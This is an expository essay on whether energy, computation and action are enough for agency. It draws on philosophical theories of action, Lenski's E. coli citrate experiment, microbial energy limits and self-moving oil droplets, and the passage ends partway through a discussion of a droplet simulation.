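# Whether energy, computation and action are enough for agency

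## What the question asks and what accounts of agency require

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. What an agent does is distinct from what merely happens to it or inside it. People and other animals are the usual examples of agents, while stones, rivers and fires are usually not counted as agents, even though they move, change and affect things near them. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what makes the difference, and so about whether bacteria, thermostats, robots and computer programs are agents. One simple answer is that having energy to run on, computing, or affecting its surroundings is enough to make a physical system an agent, or at least that all three together are enough.

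Carbon compounds combine with oxygen in a burning log and, more slowly, in the cells of a dog eating its dinner. Both processes give off carbon dioxide, water and heat. Yet eating is something the dog does, while burning only happens to the log, even though the log warms the room more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* opens with nearly the same contrast. A fire is active towards the passive log it burns, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a further sense that does not apply to the fire.

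A pocket calculator and its user differ in a similar way. A shopper wants to know what 24 tiles will cost at 17 pounds each, presses the keys, and reads 408 on the display. The calculator did all the arithmetic, but the shopper had a reason for pressing the keys and will press them again if the total looks wrong.

A burning log has a lot of energy and a large effect on the room, and a calculator computes. If neither is an agent, then energy alone is not enough for agency, and neither is computation alone or having effects alone. The claim that all three together are enough is harder to dismiss, because the clearest examples of agents have all three. A dog takes in food, its nervous system processes information, and its movements change the things around it.

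### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is sufficient for agency if everything that meets it is an agent, and necessary if nothing can be an agent without meeting it. For example, four equal sides are necessary for a square but not sufficient, since a slanted rhombus has them too. A right angle is also necessary but not sufficient. A four-sided figure with equal sides and a right angle, however, is always a square. Conditions that are individually insufficient can therefore be sufficient together, so the claim that energy, computation and action are jointly enough for agency has to be tested on its own.

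Each of these claims is universal, so one counterexample refutes it, but different claims need different counterexamples. Something that has energy but is not an agent, such as a burning log, refutes "energy suffices". Refuting "energy is necessary" would take an agent that runs on no energy, so burning logs are irrelevant to that claim. Only a single system that has energy, computes and affects its surroundings but is still not an agent would refute the combined claim. That system would also refute the three separate sufficiency claims, since it has each ingredient. A log that doesn't compute and a calculator with no food supply can't refute the combined claim, even together, because each lacks an ingredient and the claim is about systems that have all three.

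A calculator may be a counterexample to the claim that energy, computation and action are enough for agency, because it has a battery, a processor and a display that lights up. Whether it is one depends partly on what "having energy" and "acting" mean. It also depends on an account of agency that excludes calculators, which someone who regards them as very simple agents will not accept.

### Energy, metabolism and computation

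Every physical object has energy, so if energy were enough for agency, every object would be an agent, unless "energy" means something narrower. One narrower meaning is thermodynamic free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work under given conditions. A bucket of water holds a great deal of thermal energy, but none of it can drive an engine in a room at the same temperature as the water. For changes at constant temperature and pressure, chemists use the Gibbs free energy, *G* = *H* − *TS*, where *H* is the enthalpy (roughly, the heat content), *T* the absolute temperature and *S* the entropy. A reaction can proceed by itself only if it lowers *G*, and the drop in *G* is the most work the reaction can yield beyond the work of expansion. The free energy available also depends on the surroundings, so a log can release a large amount by burning in air but cannot burn in pure nitrogen.

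Available energy is free energy that a particular system can take up and convert with the parts it has. A person with only firewood to eat will starve, because the human gut has no enzymes that break down cellulose. Termites, however, can live on wood with the help of microbes in their guts.

Metabolism is the set of chemical processes by which an organism takes in matter and energy and rebuilds its own parts. A dog's cells oxidise sugars and fats in many small steps, store some of the free energy in the molecule ATP, and use it for many tasks, including making more of the enzymes that carry out those steps. A burning log also releases free energy, but the burning does not rebuild the log.

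Computation is the transformation of states that stand for numbers or other symbols, according to a rule. When a calculator multiplies 17 by 24, patterns of voltage stand for the numerals, and the circuit turns the patterns for 17 and 24 into the pattern for 408. Philosophers say that the circuit implements the multiplication, but they dispute what a physical system must be like to implement a computation. If the requirement were very loose, almost any object would count as computing almost anything. A computer needs power, but the definition of computation does not specify where the power comes from or what the results are for.

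### Two senses of "action"

In the thin sense, an action is any output of a system that changes its surroundings, as when acid corrodes metal or the Moon causes tides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with this very broad usage, in which things act on each other whenever they interact causally, and agents are virtually everywhere. If thin action were enough for agency, landslides would be agents, so it is weak evidence that a system is an agent. In the full sense, an action is something that an agent does, under the agent's guidance or for a reason. Full action is enough for agency, but only because its definition already includes an agent, so one must find out whether a system is an agent before concluding that it acts in this sense.

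The grammar of a sentence doesn't always show whether it reports an action. Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, observed that "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, although only the first reports an action. He also described three situations in which a person can correctly say "I spilled the coffee". The person may spill it on purpose. The person may empty the cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is an action but not an intentional one. Or somebody else may jiggle the person's hand, in which case the spilling is not the person's action. An older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds coughs, blushes and seizures, which people "do" in some minimal sense while remaining passive.

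An argument can slide from one sense to the other without any visible change of wording:

1. Whatever acts is an agent.
2. This system acts on its surroundings.
3. Therefore this system is an agent.

The opening premise is true if "acts" has the full sense, but the evidence for the other premise, such as a device switching on a heater, supports it only in the thin sense. If "acts" has the thin sense throughout, the opening premise is false, as the acid and the landslide show, and if it has the full sense throughout, the argument assumes its conclusion. Defining agency in terms of acting carries the same risk. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) first define agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which fits either sense. They then give the definition more content by listing internal capacities.

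The meaning of "compute" can shift in the same way. Davidson held that a miscalculation is an action because the person is calculating on purpose, even though they don't intend the wrong answer. So a person who computes a sum is doing something, but it does not follow that a circuit that computes the same sum is doing anything in that sense.

Agency is a capacity, so an agent need not perform even thin actions at every moment. A sleeping dog is still an agent. Davidson used "bodily movement" broadly, to include standing fast, so on his account a sentry who refuses to budge is acting even though nothing around him changes.

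### Action for reasons

The dominant philosophical account of agency since the mid-twentieth century starts from intentional action. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) share what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception: intentional action is more basic than action in general, and to act intentionally is, at least typically, to act for a reason. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the special sense of a request for the agent's reason. She also tied them to practical knowledge, the knowledge people have, in acting, of what they are doing.

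Davidson held that the primary reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do so. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions, intentional under "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler". He concluded that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did is intentional under some description. By this criterion, someone who spills coffee while meaning to spill tea is the agent of the spill, but someone who spills it because another person jiggled the cup is not.

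Davidson added that the primary reason causes the action, a claim on which he disagreed with Anscombe's followers. A man might want both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believe that the barber can supply both. If he goes for the haircut, either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but only one pair explains it. Davidson held that the pair that explains the trip is the one that caused it. Philosophers who deny that reasons cause actions need another way to distinguish the reason a person acted on from one he merely had.

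The causal theory has a well-known difficulty, which Davidson himself illustrated. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They cause the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he does not let go on purpose. They cause it in the wrong way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way in full. In the introduction to his collected essays, he conceded that his paper "Agency" had left the request for an analysis of agency unanswered.

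On this theory, whether a system other than an adult human is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. Davidson came to think that only creatures with language have them, and on that strict view the dog at its bowl is not an agent of the kind he described. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to animals when that best explains their behaviour. The Stanford entry on agency also sets out a milder reading, in which the theory covers one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and leaves room for simpler kinds. A minority of philosophers hold instead that an agent has an irreducible power to start things, and that no combination of states and causal relations could therefore be enough for agency.

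### Guidance by the agent

In "The Problem of Action" (1978, reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About*, 1988), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether movements count as an action depends on whether the agent is guiding them while they occur. He granted that actions have causes but denied that they must have a particular kind of causal history to be actions.

Di Nucci (2013) quotes Frankfurt's central definition in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. Behaviour is purposive when its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and when the explanation of the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. Purposive behaviour is action when the agent guides it, rather than some mechanism within the agent, such as the one that widens a person's pupils in poor light to help them see. The agent does not have to make corrections all the time. Frankfurt described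 a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. If the driver is content with its speed and direction, he may never touch the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

Frankfurt thought that there were many agents besides people, and he used spiders to argue against theories built on intention. The course notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* set out the argument in steps. A spider acts when it walks across its web, but not when somebody picks it up and moves it across. This contrast is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders have no intentions, so intention does not explain the contrast in spiders or, since the contrast is the same, in people. The notes identify the claim that the contrast is the same as the step most open to attack. A defender of Davidson can say that a walking spider and a walking woman are both active, but in different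 ways. The claim that spiders have no intentions is also less secure than it looks, because the lecturer once told students that no research could show intentions in spiders and later marked the remark as a blunder.

Frankfurt left open two questions raised in the same notes: what guidance is and when it belongs to an agent. The web guides the spider's steps, and a motorised exercise bicycle guides the legs of somebody strapped to it, but neither the web nor the bicycle is acting. Frankfurt's account therefore separates an agent's actions from its other movements more easily than it separates agents from everything else. Any device that corrects its own course meets the definition's requirement for compensating adjustments, but that doesn't show that the device itself is guiding anything.

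Defenders of the causal theory have borrowed from Frankfurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some now require that a desire or intention keep guiding the movement after starting it, or that the movement be sensitive to feedback. The climber's loosening grip meets neither condition, since his hand would have opened in the same way even if he had noticed a safety latch on the rope. Di Nucci doubts that such repairs succeed and prefers an account that does not rely on mental states as causes, though he accepts that a full guidance theory must still show that guidance is sufficient for agency.

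### Organisation, function, interpretation and the AI textbook

The organisational account ties agency to self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describe a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They count bacteria as agents because a bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and keeps itself in existence through metabolism. Its goal is to go on existing, and it needs no mental picture of that goal. On this account, artificial systems without metabolism are not agents. Some biologists think this use of the word is too broad. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, James DiFrisco objects that agency is a psychological concept from human conversation, and that natural selection already explains the goal-directed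 behaviour of organisms. Sonia Sultan replies that the biological notion is testable and does not imply conscious desire or intention.

On the functional account, agency depends on the roles that a system's internal states play, whatever the system is made of. Davidson's causal theory is functional in this broad sense, because it makes agency depend on whether certain states would cause the right movements in the right way. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness and learning, which systems can have in different degrees. They see little reason to deny some claim to agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. On their scale, a motion-sensitive light switch has only the barest beginnings of agency.

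On Daniel Dennett's interpretive account, a system is an agent if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as one, with beliefs and desires that fit its situation. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people readily describe moving geometrical shapes in a film as wanting and chasing things. On Dennett's view, that readiness is not enough to justify the description, which must also help predict what the shapes do next.

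Computer scientists often use a much broader definition. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce its outputs. "Acting" here has its thin sense. Russell and Norvig note that even a pocket calculator fits the definition, with key presses as its percepts and the display as its action, though viewing it as an agent would not help anyone understand it. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing and designing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and other things. A program can be an agent by this definition and still lack what Anscombe, Frankfurt or Barandiaran and colleagues were looking for.

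The burning log is not an agent on any of these accounts. It has no reasons, does not correct for anything, does not maintain itself, and attributing desires to it does not help anyone predict the fire. So whichever account is right, the log refutes both the claim that energy is enough for agency and the claim that thin action is enough. The calculator is a less decisive case, because it strictly meets the textbook definition of an agent but is not an agent, or is barely one, on the other accounts.

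### Five questions for each case

The harder cases lie between the log and the dog, and the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the system obtain usable energy by its own processes? A dog that finds food does. A clock that stops unless someone winds it does not, though it has free energy in its spring.
2. Does it compute? A good answer identifies the states that stand for something and the rule by which they change.
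3. Does it affect its surroundings? The question concerns action in the thin sense, so a yes leaves it open whether the system is an agent.
4. Whose norm does it meet or miss? A norm is a standard by which what a system does counts as success or failure. A calculator that shows 407 for 17 times 24 has gone wrong by the standard of its makers and users. Its goal is a derived goal, one that it has only because a designer, user or observer assigns it. A dog that finds no food will starve, whatever standard anyone applies to it.
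5. What does each account of agency conclude? Two accounts can accept the same facts about energy, computation and effects and still disagree, as the organisational and functional accounts do over the robot vacuum cleaner.

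## Citrate in a bacterial culture, an energy source the cells could not use

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and his laboratory has moved a little of each into fresh liquid every day since. The liquid contains glucose and citrate, the dissolved form of the acid in lemons. Living cells can in principle feed on either. The bacteria grew on the glucose, but for about fifteen years none of the populations grew noticeably on the citrate, although it surrounded every cell and was far more plentiful. The experiment was meant to study evolution, but it also shows that a system can be surrounded by a large store of free energy and be unable to use almost any of it.

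### Glucose and citrate in the flask

Each day the experimenters transfer one hundredth of the culture into new medium, where the cells multiply until the glucose runs out. To grow a hundredfold, the population doubles about 6.64 times (log₂ 100), and each doubling is one generation. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample at −80 °C, and it can revive those cells years later. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) lists 139 micromoles of glucose and 1,700 micromoles of citrate per litre of medium. The Barrick Lab's recipe page, *DM*, lists the same amounts.

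Glucose and citrate each have six carbon atoms per molecule, so a litre of fresh medium holds 139 × 6 = 834 micromoles of carbon in glucose and 1,700 × 6 = 10,200 in citrate, about twelve times as much. The energy ratio is somewhat smaller because citrate is already partly oxidised. Burning one molecule of glucose completely takes six molecules of oxygen, while citrate takes four and a half. The energy released is roughly proportional to the oxygen used, so the citrate holds about nine times as much energy as the glucose.

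In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), Blount traces the recipe for the medium to Bernard Davis, who was using penicillin to kill dividing bacteria in the 1940s. Davis included citrate because a little of it made the penicillin work faster, not as food. Citrate also binds iron and keeps it dissolved, and *E. coli* has a transport system for iron in this form. The medium contains much more citrate than this purpose needs, which Blount attributes to historical accident and laboratories' reluctance to change their recipes. The bacteria therefore benefited from citrate as a carrier of iron, though they could not feed on it.

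### Four requirements for availability

A cell can live on a chemical in its surroundings only if four separate things are true.

The reaction must lower the Gibbs free energy. Oxidizing citrate completely to carbon dioxide and water lowers it by about 2,000 kilojoules per mole. The yield would be far smaller without oxygen, as it would for the burning log.

Citrate molecules must get past an activation barrier, the energy they briefly need before they can react. Because of this barrier, a dish of citrate can stand in the open air for years without burning. Enzymes provide a path with lower barriers, and *E. coli* has the enzymes needed to break down citrate. The bacteria were already making citrate and breaking it down inside their cells as part of the citric acid cycle, the loop of reactions that oxidises what is left of their glucose.

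Citrate must also reach those enzymes. In a neutral solution it is negatively charged, and the oily membrane around a cell lets hardly any of it through without a transporter, a protein that moves particular molecules across. *E. coli* has a gene for a citrate transporter, called *citT*, and uses it when fermenting citrate without oxygen. To test whether the gene is also active in air, Blount and his colleagues joined its control region to genes that make cells glow. They detected no light above the background, so the cells were not making the transporter in air, where they could get the most energy from citrate.

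Finally, the reaction must be coupled to something the cell needs. Burning citrate in a dish only warms the air. In a bacterium, electrons from citrate pass along a series of membrane proteins, which use the energy released to pump protons out of the cell. As the protons flow back in, they drive an enzyme that makes ATP, which powers other work in the cell. The ancestral bacteria already made ATP this way using glucose.

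Of the four, only a way for citrate to enter the cell was clearly missing. Blount describes two other findings that support this. All the *E. coli* from farms and clinics that could grow on citrate in air carried plasmids, small extra rings of DNA, with genes for a foreign citrate transporter. In 1998, Pos and colleagues gave a laboratory strain many copies of *citT* that were always switched on, which was enough for it to grow on citrate.

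### How one population came to use citrate

On 25 January 2003 Tim Cooper, who was doing that day's transfer, noticed that one of the twelve cultures was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had always been the cause before, so the laboratory threw the culture away and restarted the population from its frozen sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and at its peak it was about ten times as cloudy as the other cultures. Its cells grew in medium with no glucose. They also had two mutations known from earlier members of that population and from none of the others, so they were not contaminants.

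Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that the ability to use citrate had first appeared, in a very weak form, by about generation 31,500. It might have taken so long because it required one extremely rare mutation, or because other mutations had to come first. To decide between these explanations, they revived frozen cells from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestor, or among 9 × 10¹² cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. When they replayed evolution from 270 samples across the population's history, 17 new citrate users arose, all from samples of generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change had made the trait more likely to evolve, though it was still very rare.

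The 2012 study identified the mutation that turned the transporter on. A stretch of DNA 2,933 base pairs long had been duplicated, with the copy directly beside the original. This put one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and the *rnk* promoter is active when oxygen is present. Blount and colleagues inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a related strain that could not use citrate. The strain began to grow on citrate more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and it grew poorly. With many copies, the same strain switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew well. The evolving population had also gained extra copies, and shortly after generation 33,000 it grew to several times its former size.

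The many-copy version worked much less well in the original ancestor. Those cells grew on citrate, but they started slowly, stopped early and behaved differently from one culture to the next. Cells therefore needed a way to take in citrate, but how much they gained from it depended on the rest of their metabolism. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes a likely reason. Early in its history, the population had adapted to living partly on acetate, which some cells released and others consumed. This seems to have changed its metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful.

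Taking in more fuel can harm a cell here because the transporter, CitT, imports a molecule of citrate only by exporting another molecule, such as succinate. Citrate has six carbons and succinate four, so two-thirds of the carbon gained is lost unless the cell can recover it. Even after the trait had improved, many citrate users died when Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) grew them on citrate alone, as reported in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. The deaths suggested a lasting mismatch between the bacterium's physiology and its new food.

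### Was the trait rare or only slow to appear?

In 1982 Barry Hall was trying to make another strain of *E. coli* grow on a different substance when, after only 14 days, he obtained bacteria that grew on the citrate in his medium. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, thought Lenski's bacteria had taken much longer because new mutants faced different conditions in his experiment. In direct selection, only the desired mutant can grow, but in Lenski's flasks, cells that could not use citrate grew on glucose every day, and a mutant that used citrate poorly had to compete with them.

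Van Hofwegen and colleagues tried several strains, including Lenski's ancestor. Some cultures had citrate as their only source of carbon, while others also had a little glucose or glycerol and went into fresh medium once a week. They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the improvements that followed took up to about 100. Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users within 63 days, or nine weekly transfers, in a medium with the same small amount of glucose and about the same amount of citrate as his. They sequenced four mutants and found the same kind of change as in his population, with extra copies of *citT* and a newly captured promoter. They concluded that the trait's rarity had been an artefact of the experimental conditions, and that no new gene function had evolved.

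The 60-hour delay in the 2012 study helps to explain the difference. A cell that needs more than 60 hours to start using citrate never does so in a flask that gets fresh medium every 24 hours, but in a weekly routine it has several days left to use it. *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016) likewise proposed that intermittent selection, rather than the population's particular history, delayed the evolution of citrate use.

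Blount and Lenski responded in an essay on Lenski's blog. According to Sandwalk (2016), a blog on biochemistry and evolution, they disputed the critics' interpretation of how quickly the new mutants arose and their rejection of historical contingency, the idea that an outcome depends on earlier chance events. The replay experiments support Blount and Lenski on contingency. Early and late cells faced the same conditions, but only the late ones produced citrate users, so conditions alone cannot explain the difference. But the critics showed that the ancestor could evolve the trait when it had more time on citrate. Both findings can be true, because a mutation that is nearly useless under daily transfers may be very useful under weekly ones. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor called the debate more about semantics than science. Such mutants remained rare under daily transfers.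 In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted that only one of the twelve populations had evolved the trait after 30 years.

Both sides accept that the cells needed a transporter. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested a strain with *citT* deleted, and it produced none of their 46 mutants. A strain without *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that can recover lost succinate, produced a citrate user, but only after 134 days.

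### How little energy a microbe can live on

The ancestral bacteria could not use a reaction that releases about 2,000 kilojoules per mole. Other microbes, living in oxygen-free mud, appear to survive on reactions that release less than a hundredth of that. Microbiologists have often assumed that a reaction must release at least 10 to 20 kilojoules per mole to support life. The reasoning is that a cell that stores energy by pumping protons across its membrane has to push each one against an electrical and chemical force, so a reaction too weak to move a proton may be no use to it.

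*Control of hydrogen concentrations by microbial sulfate reduction*, a study of coastal sediments, calculates that a reaction yielding 10 kilojoules per mole could move an average of about 0.63 protons for each molecule that reacts. Yet microbes in some of the sediments seemed to be making or consuming methane where the reactions yielded less than that. One explanation in the study is that there is no fixed minimum energy yield in those sediments, and that the rate at which energy arrives limits life.

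Power is the rate at which energy is supplied. *Power limits for microbial life* argues that growth, movement, nutrient uptake and repair all need energy at a sufficient rate, however much is available in total. Tori Hoehler, who studies the limits of habitability at NASA's Ames Research Center, is one of the researchers who have tried to work out how low that rate can go. In *Drivers of Bacterial Maintenance and Minimal Energy Requirements*, Kempes, van Bodegom and colleagues (2017), including Hoehler, use the term "basal power requirement" for the needs of a cell so short of energy that it has stopped growing and carries out only its most essential functions. Hoehler, Amend and colleagues (2024), in *Studies on life at the energetic edge*, suggest that extreme shortage of energy may be the most widespread environmental challenge for microbes, more widespread than heat or acidity.

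A minimum energy yield and a minimum power help identify where life is possible, but neither is enough to determine whether a given cell can live there. Lenski's flasks received fresh citrate every day, and its energy yield was far above any proposed minimum.

### Availability depends on the system

After the citrate users took over, cells that could not use citrate survived alongside them until at least generation 40,000, in the same flask and with the same citrate and oxygen around them. A chemist could work out how much free energy the medium held by measuring every substance in it, but would also need to know which proteins each cell made to tell which cells could use that energy. Available energy therefore depends on both the source and the organised system, and it can change when only the system changes. The citrate transporter is an example of a constraint, a structure that channels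 a flow without being used up by it.

This makes it harder to claim that anything with enough energy around it is an agent. If "having energy" means being surrounded by it, the ancestral bacteria had the citrate's energy for more than 30,000 generations but couldn't use it. The claim is more plausible if "energy" means available energy, but it is still false, because a running petrol engine meets all four requirements and few people would call it an agent. Its fuel reacts with air to release free energy, a spark gets the reaction past its activation barrier, fuel enters through a pipe, and the pistons couple the burning to a turning shaft.

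Gaining the ability to use citrate did not make the bacteria agents. They had already been feeding on glucose, growing and dividing, and so had their relatives that never used citrate. So either both kinds were agents or neither was. Davidson's theory implies that neither was, because it requires agents to have beliefs and desires.

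## Flames, storms and moving oil droplets

A candle flame maintains the conditions it needs to keep burning. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, and more heat turns the liquid into vapour, which burns. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. A petrol engine needs a new spark for each charge of fuel, but in a candle the burning vapour ignites the vapour that follows. If someone blows out the flame, the wax and oxygen remain but don't burn.

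A hurricane sustains itself in a similar way. Winds blowing over a warm sea pick up water vapour. The moist air spirals inwards and rises, and its vapour condenses and releases heat. Warm air is light, so the pressure at the centre of the storm falls. This pulls in more air and strengthens the winds, which then pick up more vapour. The storm weakens when it crosses a coast and loses its supply of warm water.

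The ancestral bacteria in Lenski's flasks could not take up the citrate around them. Flames and hurricanes do take up energy from their surroundings, and their activity draws in more. They are therefore test cases for the stronger claim that any system that turns energy into organised, self-sustaining activity is an agent.

### Persistence without regulation

The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such systems dissipative structures, ordered patterns that last only while energy flows through them. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, contrasts them with rocks. A rock is passively stable and persists unless something destroys it, whereas a dissipative structure is always falling apart and lasts only because some process keeps rebuilding it. That process has a rate, so one can ask how well a flame is staying alight, but there is no equivalent question about a rock.

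A flame therefore has something like needs, but López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that persistence is not sufficient for agency. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour, and an observer can pick out a preferred state for each of them. If that were enough, the concept of agency could no longer distinguish norms that a system generates for itself from goals that an observer attributes to it.

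Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and neither a flame nor a hurricane does this when conditions worsen. A flame burns the last of its wax as readily as the first. A hurricane goes where the surrounding winds carry it, even over land, and one that stays in place weakens itself by stirring up cold water from below. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) draws a similar line between autonomous agents and passive structures such as Bénard cells, the rolling currents that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Bénard cells appear whenever the heating is right, whereas an autonomous agent typically has to gather information about its environment and respond to it in different ways.

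Some very simple chemical systems do respond to their surroundings, and they even move towards what keeps them going.

### How an oil droplet can move by itself

The surface of a liquid is under tension because the molecules there attract one another more strongly than they attract the fluid outside. Surfactants, such as soap, collect at the surface and lower the tension. If the tension is uneven, liquid flows along the surface towards the areas of higher tension, which is called Marangoni flow. A droplet with extra surfactant at its front has lower tension there, so its surface flows from front to back. This drags the neighbouring water backwards and moves the droplet forwards.

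Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, classifies self-moving droplets by how the unevenness arises. Some have no reactive chemistry and move only while an experimenter supplies a gradient in the liquid or on the surface beneath them. Hanczyc compares their movement to a ball rolling down a hill. Others carry a chemical fuel and create their own gradient as they use it up. Still others carry a catalyst and take their fuel from the surrounding water, so they could in principle keep moving for as long as somebody supplied fuel and removed the waste. Tadashi Sugawara's team made droplets that carry a catalyst. According to Chemistry World's *Researchers have developed a new kind of self-propelling oil droplet*, the team thinks the reaction starts at one spot on the surface, its products build up there, and the flow that evens them out pushes the droplet.

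In *Fatty Acid Chemistry at the Oil−Water Interface*, Hanczyc, Toyota and colleagues (2007) studied oil droplets that carry their own fuel. They dissolved the fuel, oleic anhydride, in an oil called nitrobenzene and put droplets of the mixture into alkaline water that contained oleate, a soap. At a droplet's surface, water splits each molecule of oleic anhydride into two molecules of oleic acid, a surfactant. The droplet starts out symmetrical, but the symmetry soon breaks, currents form inside it, and it begins to move. The droplets moved away from their own waste and into fresh solution. In a pH gradient, they moved towards the more alkaline side, where the reaction runs faster. Droplets of this type can keep moving for minutes or hours, until they run out of fuel or the waste slows the reaction too much.

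### Droplets in mazes and salt gradients

Three years later, *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010) reported droplets that took the shortest path through a maze. A chemistry blog post, *The Chemotactic Droplet*, describes the set-up. The maze was made of silicone, with channels one millimetre wide, and held an alkaline solution of potassium hydroxide. The experimenters put a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at one opening and a droplet of mineral oil containing a fatty acid at the other. Acid spread from the gel through the channels and changed how the fatty acid behaved on the side of the droplet facing it. This made the surface tension uneven, and the droplet moved towards the acid at about a millimetre per second.

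The droplet did not have to try out the routes, because the acid had already spread through them. The gradient is steepest along the shortest route, and the droplet follows the steepest gradient. Hanczyc points out that a slime mould, by contrast, solves a maze by growing into many of the paths and then reinforcing the one that works. If anything in the droplet's maze computes the shortest path, it is the spreading acid together with the walls, and most of that computation is finished before the droplet starts moving.

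In 2014 Čejková, Novák and colleagues reported more detailed experiments in *Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients*. They made a shallow pool of one millilitre of sodium decanoate solution on a microscope slide and placed a five-microlitre droplet of decanol, an oily alcohol, near one end. The droplet wandered at random. After a minute they added 50 micromoles of salt at the other end. The droplet kept wandering for a while, then crossed the pool in an almost straight line to where the salt had been added, and began to wander again. Drops of plain water had no such effect.

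The experimenters added salt four times, at alternate ends of the pool, and the droplet changed direction each time. In a simple labyrinth with dead ends, it took the shortest path to a second droplet that was leaking salt, and merged with it. When it was placed halfway between 50 micromoles of salt and 10 micromoles, it moved towards the larger amount.

Čejková and colleagues also checked whether differences in surface tension could be strong enough to cause this. The force on the droplet is roughly its area seen from above multiplied by the change in surface tension per metre:

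*F* = *A* × ∂*γ*/∂*x* = (10.18 × 10⁻⁶ m²) × (0.1735 N/m²) ≈ 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ N

They estimated the water's drag at 0.03 × 10⁻⁶ newtons and the friction with the glass at 0.21 × 10⁻⁶ newtons, so the driving force is about seven times the resistance. They cautioned that other mechanisms, such as an interaction with the glass, may also contribute.

On Dennett's interpretive account, describing the droplet as wanting salt would be some reason to call it an agent if the description predicted what the droplet does next. A droplet that wanted salt and chose the larger amount should have gone for the largest amount, but when the experimenters added that amount, 100 micromoles, it only jerked briefly towards the salt and stopped. A possible physical explanation is that very concentrated salt forces the surfactant out of solution. The failed prediction is not a decisive reason to deny that the droplet is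 an agent, however, because living amoebae also lose their direction in very steep gradients, as Čejková and colleagues point out.

Frankfurt requires that a disturbance and the adjustment to it have different explanations, which separates the cases a little better. When fresh salt makes the droplet turn round, the new gradient explains both the disturbance and the turn, so the droplet fails this requirement.

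### Does moving help the droplet to last?

Egbert notes that other researchers have called the behaviour of droplets that carry their own fuel a basic form of autonomous agency or cognition. Such a droplet moves to where its own reaction runs best, which looks like behaviour that serves the system's needs. To examine this idea, he made a computer simulation of a droplet as a disc in a dish, where a fuel and an alkali react on the droplet's surface to make a surfactant.

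Egbert first asks what the self-preserving system would be. His candidate is the combination of the surface reaction, the flow it drives and the resulting movement. These three processes can stop while the oil remains. The droplet itself can't be the system, since oil in water is passively stable and needs no energy to stay as it is.

In the first simulations, as in the laboratory, the droplet could not take on more fuel. It moved towards the alkali, which made the reaction run faster. The droplet therefore used up its fuel sooner than one that Egbert held still, so movement shortened the reaction it was supposed to preserve.

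Egbert then let the simulated droplet pick up fuel from the water as well. When the fuel was most concentrated on one side of the dish and the alkali on the other, the droplet moved back and forth between them, each time towards whichever was limiting the reaction. When he made fuel harder to absorb, the droplet settled closer to the fuel. The droplet moves towards wherever the reaction is fastest, so its direction changes when what limits the reaction changes. No part of the model measures fuel or alkali and steers the droplet accordingly.

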